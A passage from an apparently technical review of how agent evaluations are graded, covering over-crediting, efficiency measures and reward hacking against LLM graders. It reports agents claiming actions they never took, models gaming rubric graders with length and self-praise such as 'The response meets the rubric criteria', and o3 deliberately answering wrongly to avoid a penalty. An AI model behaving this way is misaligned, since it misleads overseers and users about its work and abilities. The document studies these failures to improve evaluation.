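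### Accepting the agent's account of success

A grader can also fail to use evidence it has. In 50 of Mohammadi's runs, the agent followed the whole procedure and then added an invented promise to its reply. The step-checking grader caught nine of these runs. It caught all eight that used a sentence about a voucher, but only one of the 42 that used the other three sentences. In one run, the reply claimed that the agent had cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the log. The grader went through the six steps, found them in order and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92.

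In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) study over-crediting, the form of this error that matters most in deployment. A grader over-credits when it passes a failed run because the agent's account of it is fluent and confident. They consider this more serious than failing a good run, which leads to a retry, because passing a failed run can put a broken agent into use.

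RubricForge rewrites the grader's rubric without changing the model. It starts from a generic rubric and a set of runs whose true outcomes are known. The grader scores a few of these runs. A language model then reads the runs the grader got wrong, together with their true outcomes, and proposes a new rubric that describes the visible signs of success or failure. RubricForge keeps the new rubric if it agrees with the true outcomes on a separate set of runs at least as well as the best one so far. After a fixed number of attempts, it freezes the best rubric and uses it on new runs without access to their outcomes.

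The test used 62 runs from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which a run succeeds if the final database matches the expected one. Fifty-two of the runs had failed.

| Rubric | Failed runs passed (of 52) | Successful runs passed (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 9 | 2 |
| Generic, with four labelled examples | 17 | 3 |
| Rewritten by RubricForge | 6 | 2 |

The drop from nine to six is a third, not roughly a half as the paper says, and a difference of three runs is not statistically significant. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the grader passed 22 of 47 failed runs with the rewritten rubric and 23 with the generic one. The grader was also weak, a model with 7 billion parameters that had also played the agent. With the generic rubric, it passed 20 percent of the successful τ-bench runs and 17 percent of the failed ones, so its verdicts barely depended on whether the agent had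 succeeded. The study is better evidence that over-crediting happens than that rewriting a rubric fixes it.

The generic and rewritten rubrics disagreed on three runs. In one, the booking tool returned an error because the payment amount did not add up, but the agent told the customer that the flight was booked. In another, the agent described the savings from downgrading some tickets but never made the change. In the third, it promised a certificate for an order it had not verified. The grader had the tool results and errors for all three runs, but it passed them all with the generic rubric. With the rewritten rubric, it correctly failed all three, but for the booking error it cited the criterion on authenticating the user, which was not a good reason to fail the run.

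### Recorded actions and claimed actions

In the failed booking, the harness recorded the error, and the model wrote that the flight was booked. The agent's narration is also model output, so a score that rewards convincing narration can shape it.

Agents sometimes claim to have used tools they never used. In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested three agents built on OpenAI models on 20 research tasks. They wrote checklists of yes-or-no questions about how each task should be done, such as whether the agent had used a search tool or a code interpreter at a given stage. An LLM grader answered the questions from the full run, including every tool call.

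How closely an agent follows the required procedure doesn't determine whether its answer is right. One task asked for the total points scored by Formula 1 drivers over 28 in a particular race. The agent built on o3-mini skipped the race calendar, chose the wrong race and wrote as if it had run code to add up the points. It scored 25 percent on the weighted checklist and got the answer wrong. The GPT-4.1 agent got the right answer but scored 84 percent, losing marks because it did the sum without the required code interpreter. The GPT-4.1-mini agent scored 97 percent but got the answer wrong because it misidentified some of the drivers.

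Checking an agent's claim against the record is straightforward when the claim is about a tool call. If the agent reports running the tests, the harness log should contain the command that ran them, and a simple script can often look for it. Gritta and colleagues recommend this kind of check and argue that the grader needs the whole run to do it. In their study, the grader's answers matched human annotations at least 94 percent of the time, but the study covered only 20 tasks, so agreement on other work could be quite different. The models also date from 2025, and current agents may invent tool use at a different rate.

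*Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that an agent's written reasoning can sway a grader's verdict even when the actions stay the same. But removing this narration would also remove useful evidence, because tool calls rarely reveal why an agent made them. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly to avoid a penalty for doing too well. Its answers alone would have suggested that it lacked the ability. A sensible rule is to use narration as a clue to the agent's reasons and to require a harness record for any claim about what it did.

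### The case for reading logs

Kirgis and colleagues argue that nobody can evaluate agents credibly without analysing their logs. People who rely on a benchmark score infer that the agent has an ability, that the ability will be useful outside the benchmark, and that the agent is safe to deploy. Any of these inferences can be wrong without changing the score. For example, an agent that fails because of a syntax error gets the same zero as one that fails by deleting a branch of the codebase, although only the second has done damage.

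Their main evidence is a study of 13 models on the airline tasks of τ-bench. They first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, and for tasks on which the more capable agents did worse. LLM graders then read the prompts, logs and expected answers, without the recorded result, and judged whether each run deserved to pass. The researchers checked the flagged tasks by hand and found faults in 25 of the 50:

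- Nine had an expected answer that conflicted with the airline policy the agent had to follow.
- Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions.
- Eight had database or grading errors.

Removing these tasks raised the average chance of succeeding five times out of five from 20.8 to 40.0 percent. Part of that rise is arithmetic, because dropping tasks that nearly every agent fails will always raise an average, and the two averages imply that the agents' success rate on the discarded tasks was under 2 percent. The result therefore depends on whether the tasks were really broken. Another team had independently reported many of the same faults, which supports the diagnosis.

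The researchers then took 13 of the remaining tasks in which the simulated customer presses the agent to break company policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar benchmark scores, but the logs showed that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. An outcome check would probably have failed most of those runs anyway, because an improper refund changes the database. The logs also showed why the runs failed, which matters to a company whose real customers may be more persistent than the simulated ones.

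An obvious objection is that this calls for better tests rather than for reading logs. If the expected answers had been right and the instructions clear, the airline scores would not have been wrong. Kirgis and colleagues accept this in theory, but reply that designers cannot foresee every shortcut, especially as tasks get longer and agents more capable, and that unexpected behaviour shows up in the logs. Their study supports a modest version of that reply, since log analysis exposed the broken tasks. But most of those tasks could then be repaired, and after that the outcome test would work without anyone reading logs.

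A test of the final outcome can't catch faults that leave the outcome correct. In Mohammadi's set, checking the refund or escalation would catch 125 of the 300 faulty runs, but the other 175 ended with the correct refund or escalation. A designer could add a test for a missing eligibility check, but that would be a test of the log. Mohammadi chose which faults to insert, so the 175 runs don't show how common such cases are in practice.

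Another objection is that whoever reads the logs, usually another LLM grader, can be wrong too. Kirgis and colleagues answer that looking for one specific behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out the task. Mohammadi's results fit that answer for skipped checks and redundant lookups but count against it for invented promises, which the grader mostly missed even though the prompt described all three. Kirgis and colleagues recommend comparing the grader's labels with human ones before relying on them, using logs that nobody used to write the rubric. They also want the log to include the grader's input, rubric and decision, so that a reviewer can tell whether a wrong verdict came from missing evidence or from evidence the grader had but did not use.

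## How efficiency is mismeasured

Even with a complete log, someone has to judge whether an agent worked efficiently. If the log shows thirty tool calls, they have to decide whether calls are the right thing to count and how many the task needed. Either decision can reverse the ranking of two agents.

### What each measure leaves out

Evaluators choose among at least seven measures. Several of them count tokens, the word fragments in which providers measure and bill text.

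| Measure | What it counts | What it fails to count |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Rounds in which the model reads its input and responds | How much work a round contains |
| Tool calls | Requests to the agent's tools | Work inside a call; reasoning between calls; time spent waiting |
| Dialogue turns | Messages to the user | Everything the agent does between messages |
| Visible tokens | Text that the provider returns | Reasoning that the provider withholds; computation by tools |
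| Hidden reasoning tokens | Reasoning that the provider bills for but withholds | Whether the reasoning helped; computation by tools |
| Elapsed time | Seconds from start to finish | How much work ran in parallel |
| Money | The bill for tokens and sometimes for tools | Computation on the user's own machines; the time of whoever checks the result |

Step and call counts fall when an agent packs many operations into one script, as the retrying agent could. A call count also misses whether the agent could have saved time by making calls together. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MCPAgentBench*, tested 11 models on 178 tasks with simulated tools. One score required the right calls, and a stricter one also required the same order as the reference solution, including calls in parallel. On everyday tasks that needed two independent calls, GPT-5 made the right calls 74 percent of the time but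 never made them in parallel. It therefore needed an extra round trip for the same number of calls. (Two other OpenAI models also scored zero on the stricter test, so the cause may be the way the test software called OpenAI's models.)

Suppose two coding agents produce the same correct patch and the same closing message. Agent A works in twelve small steps and reasons briefly. Agent B packs thirty commands into five scripts and does lengthy hidden reasoning.

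| Measure | Run A | Run B | Looks more efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps or tool calls | 12 | 5 | B |
| Commands executed | 12 | 30 | A |
| Visible output tokens | 4,000 | 2,500 | B |
| Output tokens, including hidden reasoning | 5,000 | 11,500 | A |
| Elapsed time | 4 minutes | 6 minutes | A |
| Cost at full price | $0.170 | $0.155 | B |
| Cost with a discount on repeated input | $0.080 | $0.128 | A |

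Prices are $1 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Run A uses 120,000 input tokens, compared with B's 40,000, because the harness resends the conversation at every step. Providers often charge less for input they have recently processed. If 100,000 of A's input tokens and 30,000 of B's qualify for a 90 percent discount, A becomes the cheaper run even though neither agent behaved differently.

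### Reasoning tokens that outsiders cannot recount

Many models reason before they respond, and providers differ in how much of that reasoning they return. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kimi-K3 exposes all of its reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro gives a summary and the Claude models give none.

The provider still reports how many tokens it is charging for. Zeng and colleagues found that the output usage providers reported closely matched their own counts, but a recount needs the text. When a provider withholds the reasoning, a customer can subtract the visible tokens from the reported total but has no text to check the remainder against. The provider also has a financial interest in the number because it charges by the token. Response time offers a rough check, since a model takes time to produce tokens, but hardware and server load affect it too.

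The reported figure is therefore good evidence of what a customer paid but weaker evidence of how much computation the model did. It is also hard to compare across models, because a token from a large model generally takes more computation than one from a small model, and different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Ratios such as Liu and colleagues' score per thousand output tokens have the same weakness.

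### Cost per success

Cost of pass combines the bill with the success rate. *Efficient Agents* (2025), from a team at the electronics company OPPO, defines it as

cost of pass = C / R, with C = n_in · c_in + n_out · c_out

C is the cost of one attempt and R is the success rate. n_in and n_out are the numbers of input and output tokens, and c_in and c_out are their prices. If attempts succeed independently with probability R, one success takes 1/R attempts on average, so its expected cost is C/R.

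The team ran several models on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $2.19 per question and answered 61.8 percent correctly, for a cost of pass of $3.54. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open model, cost $0.023 per question and answered 17.6 percent correctly, for a cost of pass of $0.13. By this measure the small model is 27 times as efficient, although it failed more than four questions in five. Its cost of pass on the hardest questions is infinite because it answered none of them correctly, but the overall figure does not show this.

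The formula also leaves out the cost of checking whether an answer is correct. If checking each answer takes $5 worth of a person's time, the cost of a correct answer rises to $11.63 with Claude and $28.57 with Qwen, and the ranking reverses. Cost of pass also leaves out the value of a success. In the hidden-retry example, a single attempt has a lower cost of pass than three attempts, though three give the highest net value.

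Even the cost of an attempt can be uncertain. *Efficient Agents* lists one GPT-4.1 setup at $0.705 in one place and $0.521 in another, with the same accuracy and the same 243,000 tokens in both. The resulting cost of pass is either $1.32 or $0.98.

### Excess over a human reference

A raw count can't distinguish a wasteful run from a run on a demanding task. One remedy is to set a reference f for each task and count only the excess:

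e = max(0, c − f)

Here c is the number of calls or turns the agent used. In *RideWay*, Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) built such a measure at the ride-hailing company Didi. Their benchmark has 58 tasks in Chinese, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and uses 26 tools to find places, estimate journeys and book rides. Human annotators first did the tasks in the agent's role. For each task, the reference number of calls is the median number of tool calls they made, and the reference number of turns is the median number of messages they sent.

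The researchers then ran 24 models three times on every task. They excluded versions with hidden reasoning, because nobody could compare that effort with visible calls and messages. A panel of three LLM graders decided which runs had succeeded, and a failed run scored zero. To weigh calls against turns, annotators read pairs of successful runs on the same task and chose the more efficient one. The researchers gave each run a cost C = a · e_calls + b · e_turns, and assumed that the chance of an annotator preferring run i to run j rises with C_j − C_i. Fitting a and b to 320 judgments gave this score for a successful run:

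U = 0.884^(excess calls) × 0.783^(excess turns)

Each extra call reduces the score by about 12 percent and each extra turn by about 22 percent. In one successful run, an agent booking a ride to a McDonald's guessed five wrong locations before using the destination it had been given, and it retried its bookings. It made 18 extra calls and took no extra turns, so it scored 0.11. In another, the customer twice told the agent to handle an airport pickup itself, but the agent asked for the same address three times. It made one extra call and took seven extra turns, so it scored 0.16.

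Han and colleagues tested the score on tasks they had not used to fit it. It matched the annotators' judgments on 78.7 percent of 75 pairs, but the rate of agreement depended on how the runs differed.

| Pairs of successful runs | Number | Agreement with annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Excess turns differ by more than 3 | 41 | 100% |
| Excess turns differ by 1 to 3 | 12 | 58.3% |
| Only tool calls differ | 22 | 50.0% |

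In the last group, annotators preferred the run with fewer calls 11 times and the run with more calls 11 times. Their choices weren't random, since a second annotator who judged 23 such pairs agreed with the first on 78 percent of them. The score agreed with the two annotators on only 52 and 61 percent. The annotators could apparently see in the transcripts which extra calls had helped the customer. The fitted weights also added little, since the unweighted sum of excess calls and excess turns predicted 77.3 percent of the judgments.

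Among 496 successful runs in the comparisons, only 28.8 percent had no excess calls, 34.3 percent had no excess turns and 10.3 percent had neither. These figures may overstate waste. The researchers deliberately picked pairs that differed in calls or turns, so the runs may not be typical, and the reference is a median, so up to half of the annotators' own runs could exceed it. The model rankings are better evidence that a successful model isn't necessarily efficient, since the model with the highest success rate, 87.4 percent, ranked only tenth for efficiency.

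### Excess over an exact minimum

*DetourBench* (2026) replaces the human reference with a provable minimum. Each task is a small artificial world of records and actions in a field such as software, banking or customs. Opening one record may reveal others, and some actions become available only after the agent has read certain records. Every access counts as one unit, including each one in a batch, so grouping requests does not lower the count. Reasoning that leads to no access adds nothing to the count, however long it is.

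Because the world is finite, a program can search all the routes and find the smallest number of accesses, L, that completes the task. For an agent that used C accesses, the two main measures are

attainment = L / C, for successful runs

normalised detour = (C + R − L) / L

R is the smallest number of further accesses that an unfinished run would need to succeed, and is zero for a successful run. (In cost of pass, R is a success rate.) On one freight task with L = 20, GLM-5.2 gave up after 26 accesses, one short of success, so R = 1 and its normalised detour is (26 + 1 − 20) / 20 = 0.35. Normalised detour is undefined if the agent has committed to a wrong answer it can't undo.

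Five models attempted 25 tasks three times each, for 375 runs.

| Model | Success rate | Mean attainment on successes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% | 0.890 |
| Kimi K3 | 92.0% | 0.861 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.3% | 0.803 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 60.0% | 0.806 |
| GLM-5.2 | 58.7% | 0.836 |

GLM-5.2 succeeded least often, but when it succeeded, it took shorter routes than DeepSeek and Qwen. This was also true on the 13 tasks that all five models solved, so easier tasks do not explain the difference.

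On eight tasks every model succeeded every time, so an outcome grader could not distinguish them, yet their attainment differed by 0.07 to 0.19. The task with the largest difference required at least 15 accesses. Claude averaged 17.0 and GLM 21.7, and GLM had read about rejected fixes and unrelated software packages. Neither model repeated an access or made an invalid one, so a check for duplicate calls would have rated them the same. These tasks do not show how often such differences arise in practice, because the designers selected most of them to separate models by success or cost.

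The access limit on each run also affects the average attainment. An agent could use only about one and a half times the minimum number of accesses, so a successful run could not have an attainment much below two-thirds. Longer searches counted as failures and were left out of the average. Of the 99 failed runs, 95 hit the limit, with a median of three more accesses needed to finish.

The minimum assumes perfect hindsight. Suppose the fact an agent needs is in one of four records with similar titles, and nothing indicates which. The search program has access to the answer, so it opens one record. An agent without that access opens 2.5 on average, however sensibly it behaves. That is 1.5 more than the minimum, an average detour of 150 percent.

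Measured efficiency depends strongly on the information agents are given, as an experiment with 40 pairs of problems shows. Both versions of a problem had the same records, answer and minimum, but only one contained a sentence pointing to a view of the rules as they stood on a given date. Four models tried each version three times. Without the sentence, use of the view fell by 63 percentage points and success by 41, and the agents read 2.9 more irrelevant provisions per run. Even where the same model succeeded on both versions, mean attainment fell from 0.763 to 0.637. The agents had the same abilities in both versions, so the extra reading reflected the missing information as well as their efficiency.

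### The share of output that was wasted

The waste ratio asks how much of what an agent produced was unnecessary:

waste ratio = cost of output marked as removable / cost of all audited output

Zeng and colleagues applied it to six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on tasks in customer service, software engineering and general tool use. They routed every request through a program that recorded the conversation. An LLM grader then read each complete run, without knowing whether it had succeeded, and quoted every passage that the agent could have left out without affecting the outcome. The software located each quotation in the log, removed it and counted the tokens again. The grader sorted the passages into four kinds:

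- *Restatement* repeats something already in the conversation, such as a policy the agent has just read.
- *Duplicate fetching* retrieves information the agent already has and that has not changed. Running a test again after an edit does not count, because the earlier result no longer applies.
- *Padding* does nothing for the task, like a long expression of sympathy in a refund request.
- *A detour* is exploration that turns out to be unnecessary, although it may have looked reasonable at the time.

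About 18 percent of output tokens fell into these categories. Detours were the largest category for almost every model, so much of the 18 percent is waste only in hindsight. The share varied more between benchmarks than between models. Some of the waste came from the harnesses, three of which started software tasks in the wrong Python environment, leading to failed imports and repeated attempts to fix them.

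To test whether the marked passages could be removed, the researchers deleted some of them from Kimi-K3's runs and let the agent continue. They also had a grader prune only restatement and padding from the reasoning while the agent worked. The model then wrote a new response from what remained.

| Pruning during the run | Software tasks solved | General tool tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 65.0% |
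| Restatement and padding (41% and 46% of reasoning) | 89.5% | 62.3% |
| All reasoning | 73.0% | 56.0% |

Pruning did much less harm than deleting all the reasoning. The clearest exception was in the other test, where removing marked passages after the first turn of general tool tasks reduced the share solved from 75.3 to 65.6 percent. Nine tasks got worse and none got better.

The word "waste" is too strong for what these tests show. The grader removed the marked passages only after the model had written them, and the remaining reasoning may have depended on them. The tests therefore show that later work seldom needs the text, but not that the model could have reached the same point without writing it. The tests of task success also did not cover detours, the largest category.

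The audit compared models only on their visible replies and tool calls, because only Kimi-K3 exposed its full reasoning. This matters because waste can move between visible output and hidden reasoning. When the researchers switched on Kimi-K3's reasoning, its visible output generally became less wasteful. Raising the effort setting from low to high then made the reasoning longer and more wasteful. If a model conceals its reasoning, an audit could record the drop in visible waste as an improvement and miss the added waste in the reasoning.

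The ratio also excludes input tokens. If an agent reads a long file twice, the audit counts the short command that requested it again, but not the thousands of tokens that came back, or those same tokens when they are sent again at each later step.

The waste ratio can also stay low while spending grows. On tasks that Kimi-K3 solved at both its high and maximum effort settings, the maximum setting cost 1.62 times as much, but the waste ratio rose only from 23.7 to 24.9 percent. The grader counted most of the extra work as useful even though it changed no outcome. Without internet access, the agents kept retrying downloads that could not work and wrote much more, but their waste ratios fell because the grader rated each retry as reasonable on its own.

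### Graders that rate efficiency

A grader can also read a log and give the whole run an efficiency score instead of marking passages. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of specialised graders developed at the data company Snowflake. The execution efficiency grader looked for redundant steps, unneeded tool calls and excessive use of resources. It was a version of Claude Sonnet 4 prompted with a description of the agent and one or two examples.

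The test used 59 runs of a research agent in which experts had already marked 281 errors. Annotators classified 119 of these as efficiency problems, and the grader identified 111 of them, or 93 percent. Its precision was 76 percent, but this covers only errors the experts had listed, so it measures how well the grader separated efficiency problems from other known errors, not how often it criticised sound steps.

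The overall scores were much less accurate. The grader and a human annotator scored each run from 0 to 3. After the researchers merged the two middle scores, the grader and annotator agreed on only 36 percent of runs, the lowest figure among six graders. Their original scores were within one point of each other on 95 percent of runs and had a correlation of 0.62, so the grader could partly distinguish better runs from worse ones. Jia and colleagues suspect that it lowered scores for errors unrelated to efficiency.

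The efficiency grader was also the most consistent of the six. Across five runs on the same logs, its scores had a reliability coefficient of 0.93, where 1 means perfect agreement, but this consistency doesn't show that the scores were accurate. In a second test, on a Snowflake product, the efficiency grader matched human scores on 15 of 17 runs, which are too few to show much about how it would do elsewhere. A developer could reasonably use such a grader to find steps worth reviewing, but training an agent on its scores would be riskier.

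A grader might reward waste if it treats length as a sign of care. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) proposes a test for this. The test adds redundant repeated steps to the end of a good run, then asks a grader whether the original or the padded run is better. It asks again with the order swapped, in case the grader favours whichever comes first. The grader's trajectory-length bias is the share of choices that go to the longer run.

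KC describes this test for agents but reports results only for written answers. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 grader chose between an answer and a copy padded with repeated sentences. It picked the padded copy in 3 of 40 comparisons in English, 7 in Arabic, 7 in Swahili and 10 in Hindi, which is some evidence against a strong preference for length in this model. The differences between languages are uncertain because the comparisons came from only ten answers per language.

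This study does not measure padding bias in the grading of agent runs, which remains a plausible risk. The proposed test may be too easy, because exact repetition at the end of a log is easier to spot than a series of plausible but unnecessary searches. The test also gives the grader a shorter run for comparison, which a grader scoring one run at a time doesn't have.

### Checks and exploration that look like waste

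One objection to all these measures is that good work often includes steps that turn out not to matter. Suppose a check costs $1 and has a 5 percent chance of catching a fault that would cost $50. The check saves $2.50 on average, which is more than it costs, so the agent should make it. But in 95 percent of runs it finds nothing, and removing it would leave the result unchanged. Anyone who judges each of those runs in hindsight could classify a worthwhile check as waste.

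At Mohammadi's refund desk, the shortest route to a correct refund skips the eligibility check because the refund tool does not require it. Rewarding agents for short routes there would reward the fault that Mohammadi inserted. *DetourBench* avoids this by requiring agents to read the necessary evidence before they can finish, so the shortest route includes that step. Designers can do this only for checks they think of in advance.

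The ride-hailing results support the same conclusion. Han and colleagues give the example of an agent that compares travel times to several pickup points before booking. It makes more calls than an agent that guesses, but is more likely to respect the customer's constraints. They still penalise every excess call because annotators generally preferred runs with fewer. That is defensible for comparing averages across many runs, but it is a poor way to judge a particular call, because annotators were evenly split on pairs that differed only in tool calls.

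The objection doesn't justify every step that an agent might call exploration. Reading an unchanged file three times is unlikely to reveal anything, and asking a customer for the same address again wastes the customer's time. A grader can better judge a step by whether it was worth the time and resources it used, given what the agent knew when it took it. A log can help with that judgment, but one successful run can't show how often the same kind of step prevents a failure. To measure that, an evaluator could run the agent many times with and without the step and compare the time and resources used, as well as the outcomes. The runs have to include cases where the step matters. For the eligibility check, those are cases where the customer doesn't qualify, and the outcome test must count paying that customer as a failure.

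## What happens when a model is optimised against the grader

When a developer trains a model on a grader's scores, those scores shape the answers that the grader judges later. Training makes any behaviour that earns credit more common, even if it doesn't deserve the credit, so a grading error that is rare on ordinary answers can become frequent. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model's score keeps rising but the quality of its answers does not.

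### Training against a weak grader and a strong one

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to answer medical and scientific questions. Every question had its own rubric. An LLM grader decided whether each criterion held, and the model's reward was

R = (Σ₊ wₖ·gₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ|·(1 − gₖ)) / Σ |wₖ|

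Here gₖ is 1 if the grader finds that criterion k holds and 0 if it doesn't, and wₖ is the criterion's weight. Σ₊ sums over criteria with positive weights, which describe what a good answer has. Σ₋ sums over criteria with negative weights, which describe faults, so the model earns credit by avoiding them. In these datasets every weight was positive, so the reward was the share of the rubric's total weight that the grader credited.

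To measure how much of this reward was justified, the researchers had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 apply the same rubrics to the same answers. This panel had no influence on training. The researchers trained the model separately against a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of the medical criteria and 76 percent of the scientific ones, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92 percent in both fields.

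Every 25 training steps, the researchers listed the criteria for which the model had gained credit since the previous check. The exploitation rate is

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose an answer gains credit for three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2. If the whole panel rejects the first and accepts the other two, the rate is 5/10, or 50 percent. If even one panel member accepts the first, the rate is zero, so the measure probably understates the problem.

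| Training grader | Field | Verdicts that wrongly gave credit, before training | New credit that the panel rejected | Growth in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% | 4.1 times |
| Weak | Science | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% | 2.4 times |
| Strong | Medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 2.8 times |
| Strong | Science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend | 1.6 times |

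The first error column gives wrong credits as a share of all verdicts, and the second gives them as a share of newly earned credits. Despite this difference, a developer who knew only that the weak grader wrongly gave credit in a tenth of its medical verdicts would not have expected most of the model's later gains to be undeserved. Koretz and colleagues gave the same warning about school tests.

Part of the rise may come from how new credit is counted. Each check is compared only with the previous one, so a criterion that gains credit, loses it and gains it again counts twice. When real improvement runs out, these repeat gains make up a larger share of the new credit, and the rate can rise even if the model exploits the grader no more than before. The panel's scores are clearer evidence. In the medical run with the weak grader, the panel's average score rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250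 and fell to 0.360 by step 450, while the training grader's score kept rising almost to the end.

The results were similar on an outside test, HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The same model rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain (the paper says a quarter). With the strong grader, the model reached 0.319 and kept nearly all of its gain. Training against the weak grader still left the model better than it started, at least by this rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal for when to stop training, since the training grader's score did not reveal the decline.

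Larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points. The researchers ran each setting only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between training runs.

The weak and strong graders wrongly gave credit 53,447 times in total. In 36 percent of these cases, the answer supplied only some of the things the criterion asked for. In another 35 percent, the answer at most implied what was required, and in 29 percent it gave a related topic or concept instead. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. A language model sorted the mistakes, so the categories are rough. They suggest that training made the weak grader's existing kinds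 of mistakes more frequent instead of introducing unusual new ones.

### A higher rubric score and a worse answer

A strong grader can apply a rubric accurately and still reward the wrong thing. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model that they had trained with the strong grader and compared its answers with the untrained model's on 500 questions. With the rubric in hand, the panel preferred the trained model on 86 percent of questions. Without it, the same three panel members preferred the untrained model on 78 percent. They also rated both sets of answers from 1 to 7:

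| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics plausibly explain this. About 90 percent of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain format, while under 9 percent rewarded it for being correct throughout or for leaving something out. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing all the ways it might mislead or ramble.

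The model's improvement followed those weights. Before training, it met 27.6 percent of the criteria that called for including something, and afterwards it met 42.5 percent. Its success rate on the other criteria fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6 to 60.4 percent. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and answers that met more criteria tended to be longer. Longer answers contained more false claims, mainly because they contained more claims overall. The proportion of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with the rubric score.

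These are correlations, and the researchers did not train a model on reweighted rubrics to test the explanation. The comparison without the rubric also favoured the untrained model, because its prompt told the panel to rate a list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. All the judges were language models, and a patient might value completeness more than they did. Still, the wording of a prompt is unlikely to explain a drop of 2.9 points in conciseness.

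The loss varied by setting. In science, the model lost only 0.31 points of overall quality with the strong grader, compared with 1.65 with the weak grader. On HealthBench's questions, the medical model lost 0.24 points overall.

The panel and the training grader could both see that the answers were long, but the rubric gave the training grader little reason to mark them down. A better rubric might fix that, but it would not help with an agent's discarded attempts or skipped checks if the grader can't see them. Of the experiments on training, this one comes closest to showing the neglect of hidden process, although the neglected qualities were visible in the answers.

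### Biases planted on purpose

Mahmoud and colleagues had to infer their graders' faults from disagreements with other models. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a known fault instead. The study reproduces reward hacking under controlled conditions and does not repeat Mahmoud's experiment. Its reward adds a bonus to an ordinary rubric score:

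biased score = ordinary score + 0.5 · b

A second grader sets the bonus b to 1 if it finds a chosen feature in the answer and to 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself and a fixed output format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with each bonus on an instruction-following dataset and a dataset of health conversations.

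In six of the eight runs, the model learned to produce the feature. The biased score kept rising while the ordinary score stalled or fell. In the other two, the researchers suspect that the feature was too rare in the model's answers for training to pick it up. They then tested the models on separate benchmarks for the two kinds of task:

| Training | Instruction following (IFBench) | Health (HealthBench) |
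|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Ordinary score only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Bonus for a format | 27.3 | feature not learned |
| Bonus for blessings | feature not learned | 43.2 |

Every model that learned a planted feature did worse than the model trained on the ordinary score, and four of the six did worse than the untrained model. None of the features requires a bad answer. A model could have added a sentence of self-praise to an excellent answer, but rewarding the feature apparently left less pressure to improve the rest of the answer.

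The model learned some features much sooner than others. It learned to add blessings after 68 steps in the health run, but took 478 steps to learn self-praise in the instruction run. To explain this, the researchers compared how often each feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. Particular words and blessings, which the model learned early, were about equally common in both. Self-praise, which it learned last, was more common in unsuccessful answers. By this logic, training should reinforce an agent's extra attempts early, because they tend to accompany success, but the researchers didn't test this.

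These runs show what a bias can do, but not how often real graders have one that strong. The bonus of 0.5 equalled the ordinary score that an answer had to exceed for the study to count it as successful. Real biases may be weaker, and several may act at once. In a selection of runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, the model still found the features in a similar order.

### Answers that claim to meet the rubric

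Self-praise can also emerge when nobody deliberately rewards it. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, compared two ways of preparing a model for training on rubric scores. In the baseline, the model first imitated complete answers by a stronger model that had read the rubric. In the researchers' method, the model wrote its own answers and learned to match the stronger model's predictions for each next word. The researchers then trained both versions on scores from an LLM grader, Qwen3-32B.

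A keyword search flagged answers that mentioned the rubric or stated that they were correct, well structured or long enough. After 600 steps of training on science questions, it flagged 75.2 percent of the baseline's answers and 1.7 percent of the other method's. One question asked for the derivation of a Boltzmann distribution, a formula from statistical physics. The baseline's answer described a derivation without giving one, stated that it was at least 7,000 words long and ended, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The grader gave it full marks, while an answer from the other model that contained actual formulas scored 0.648.

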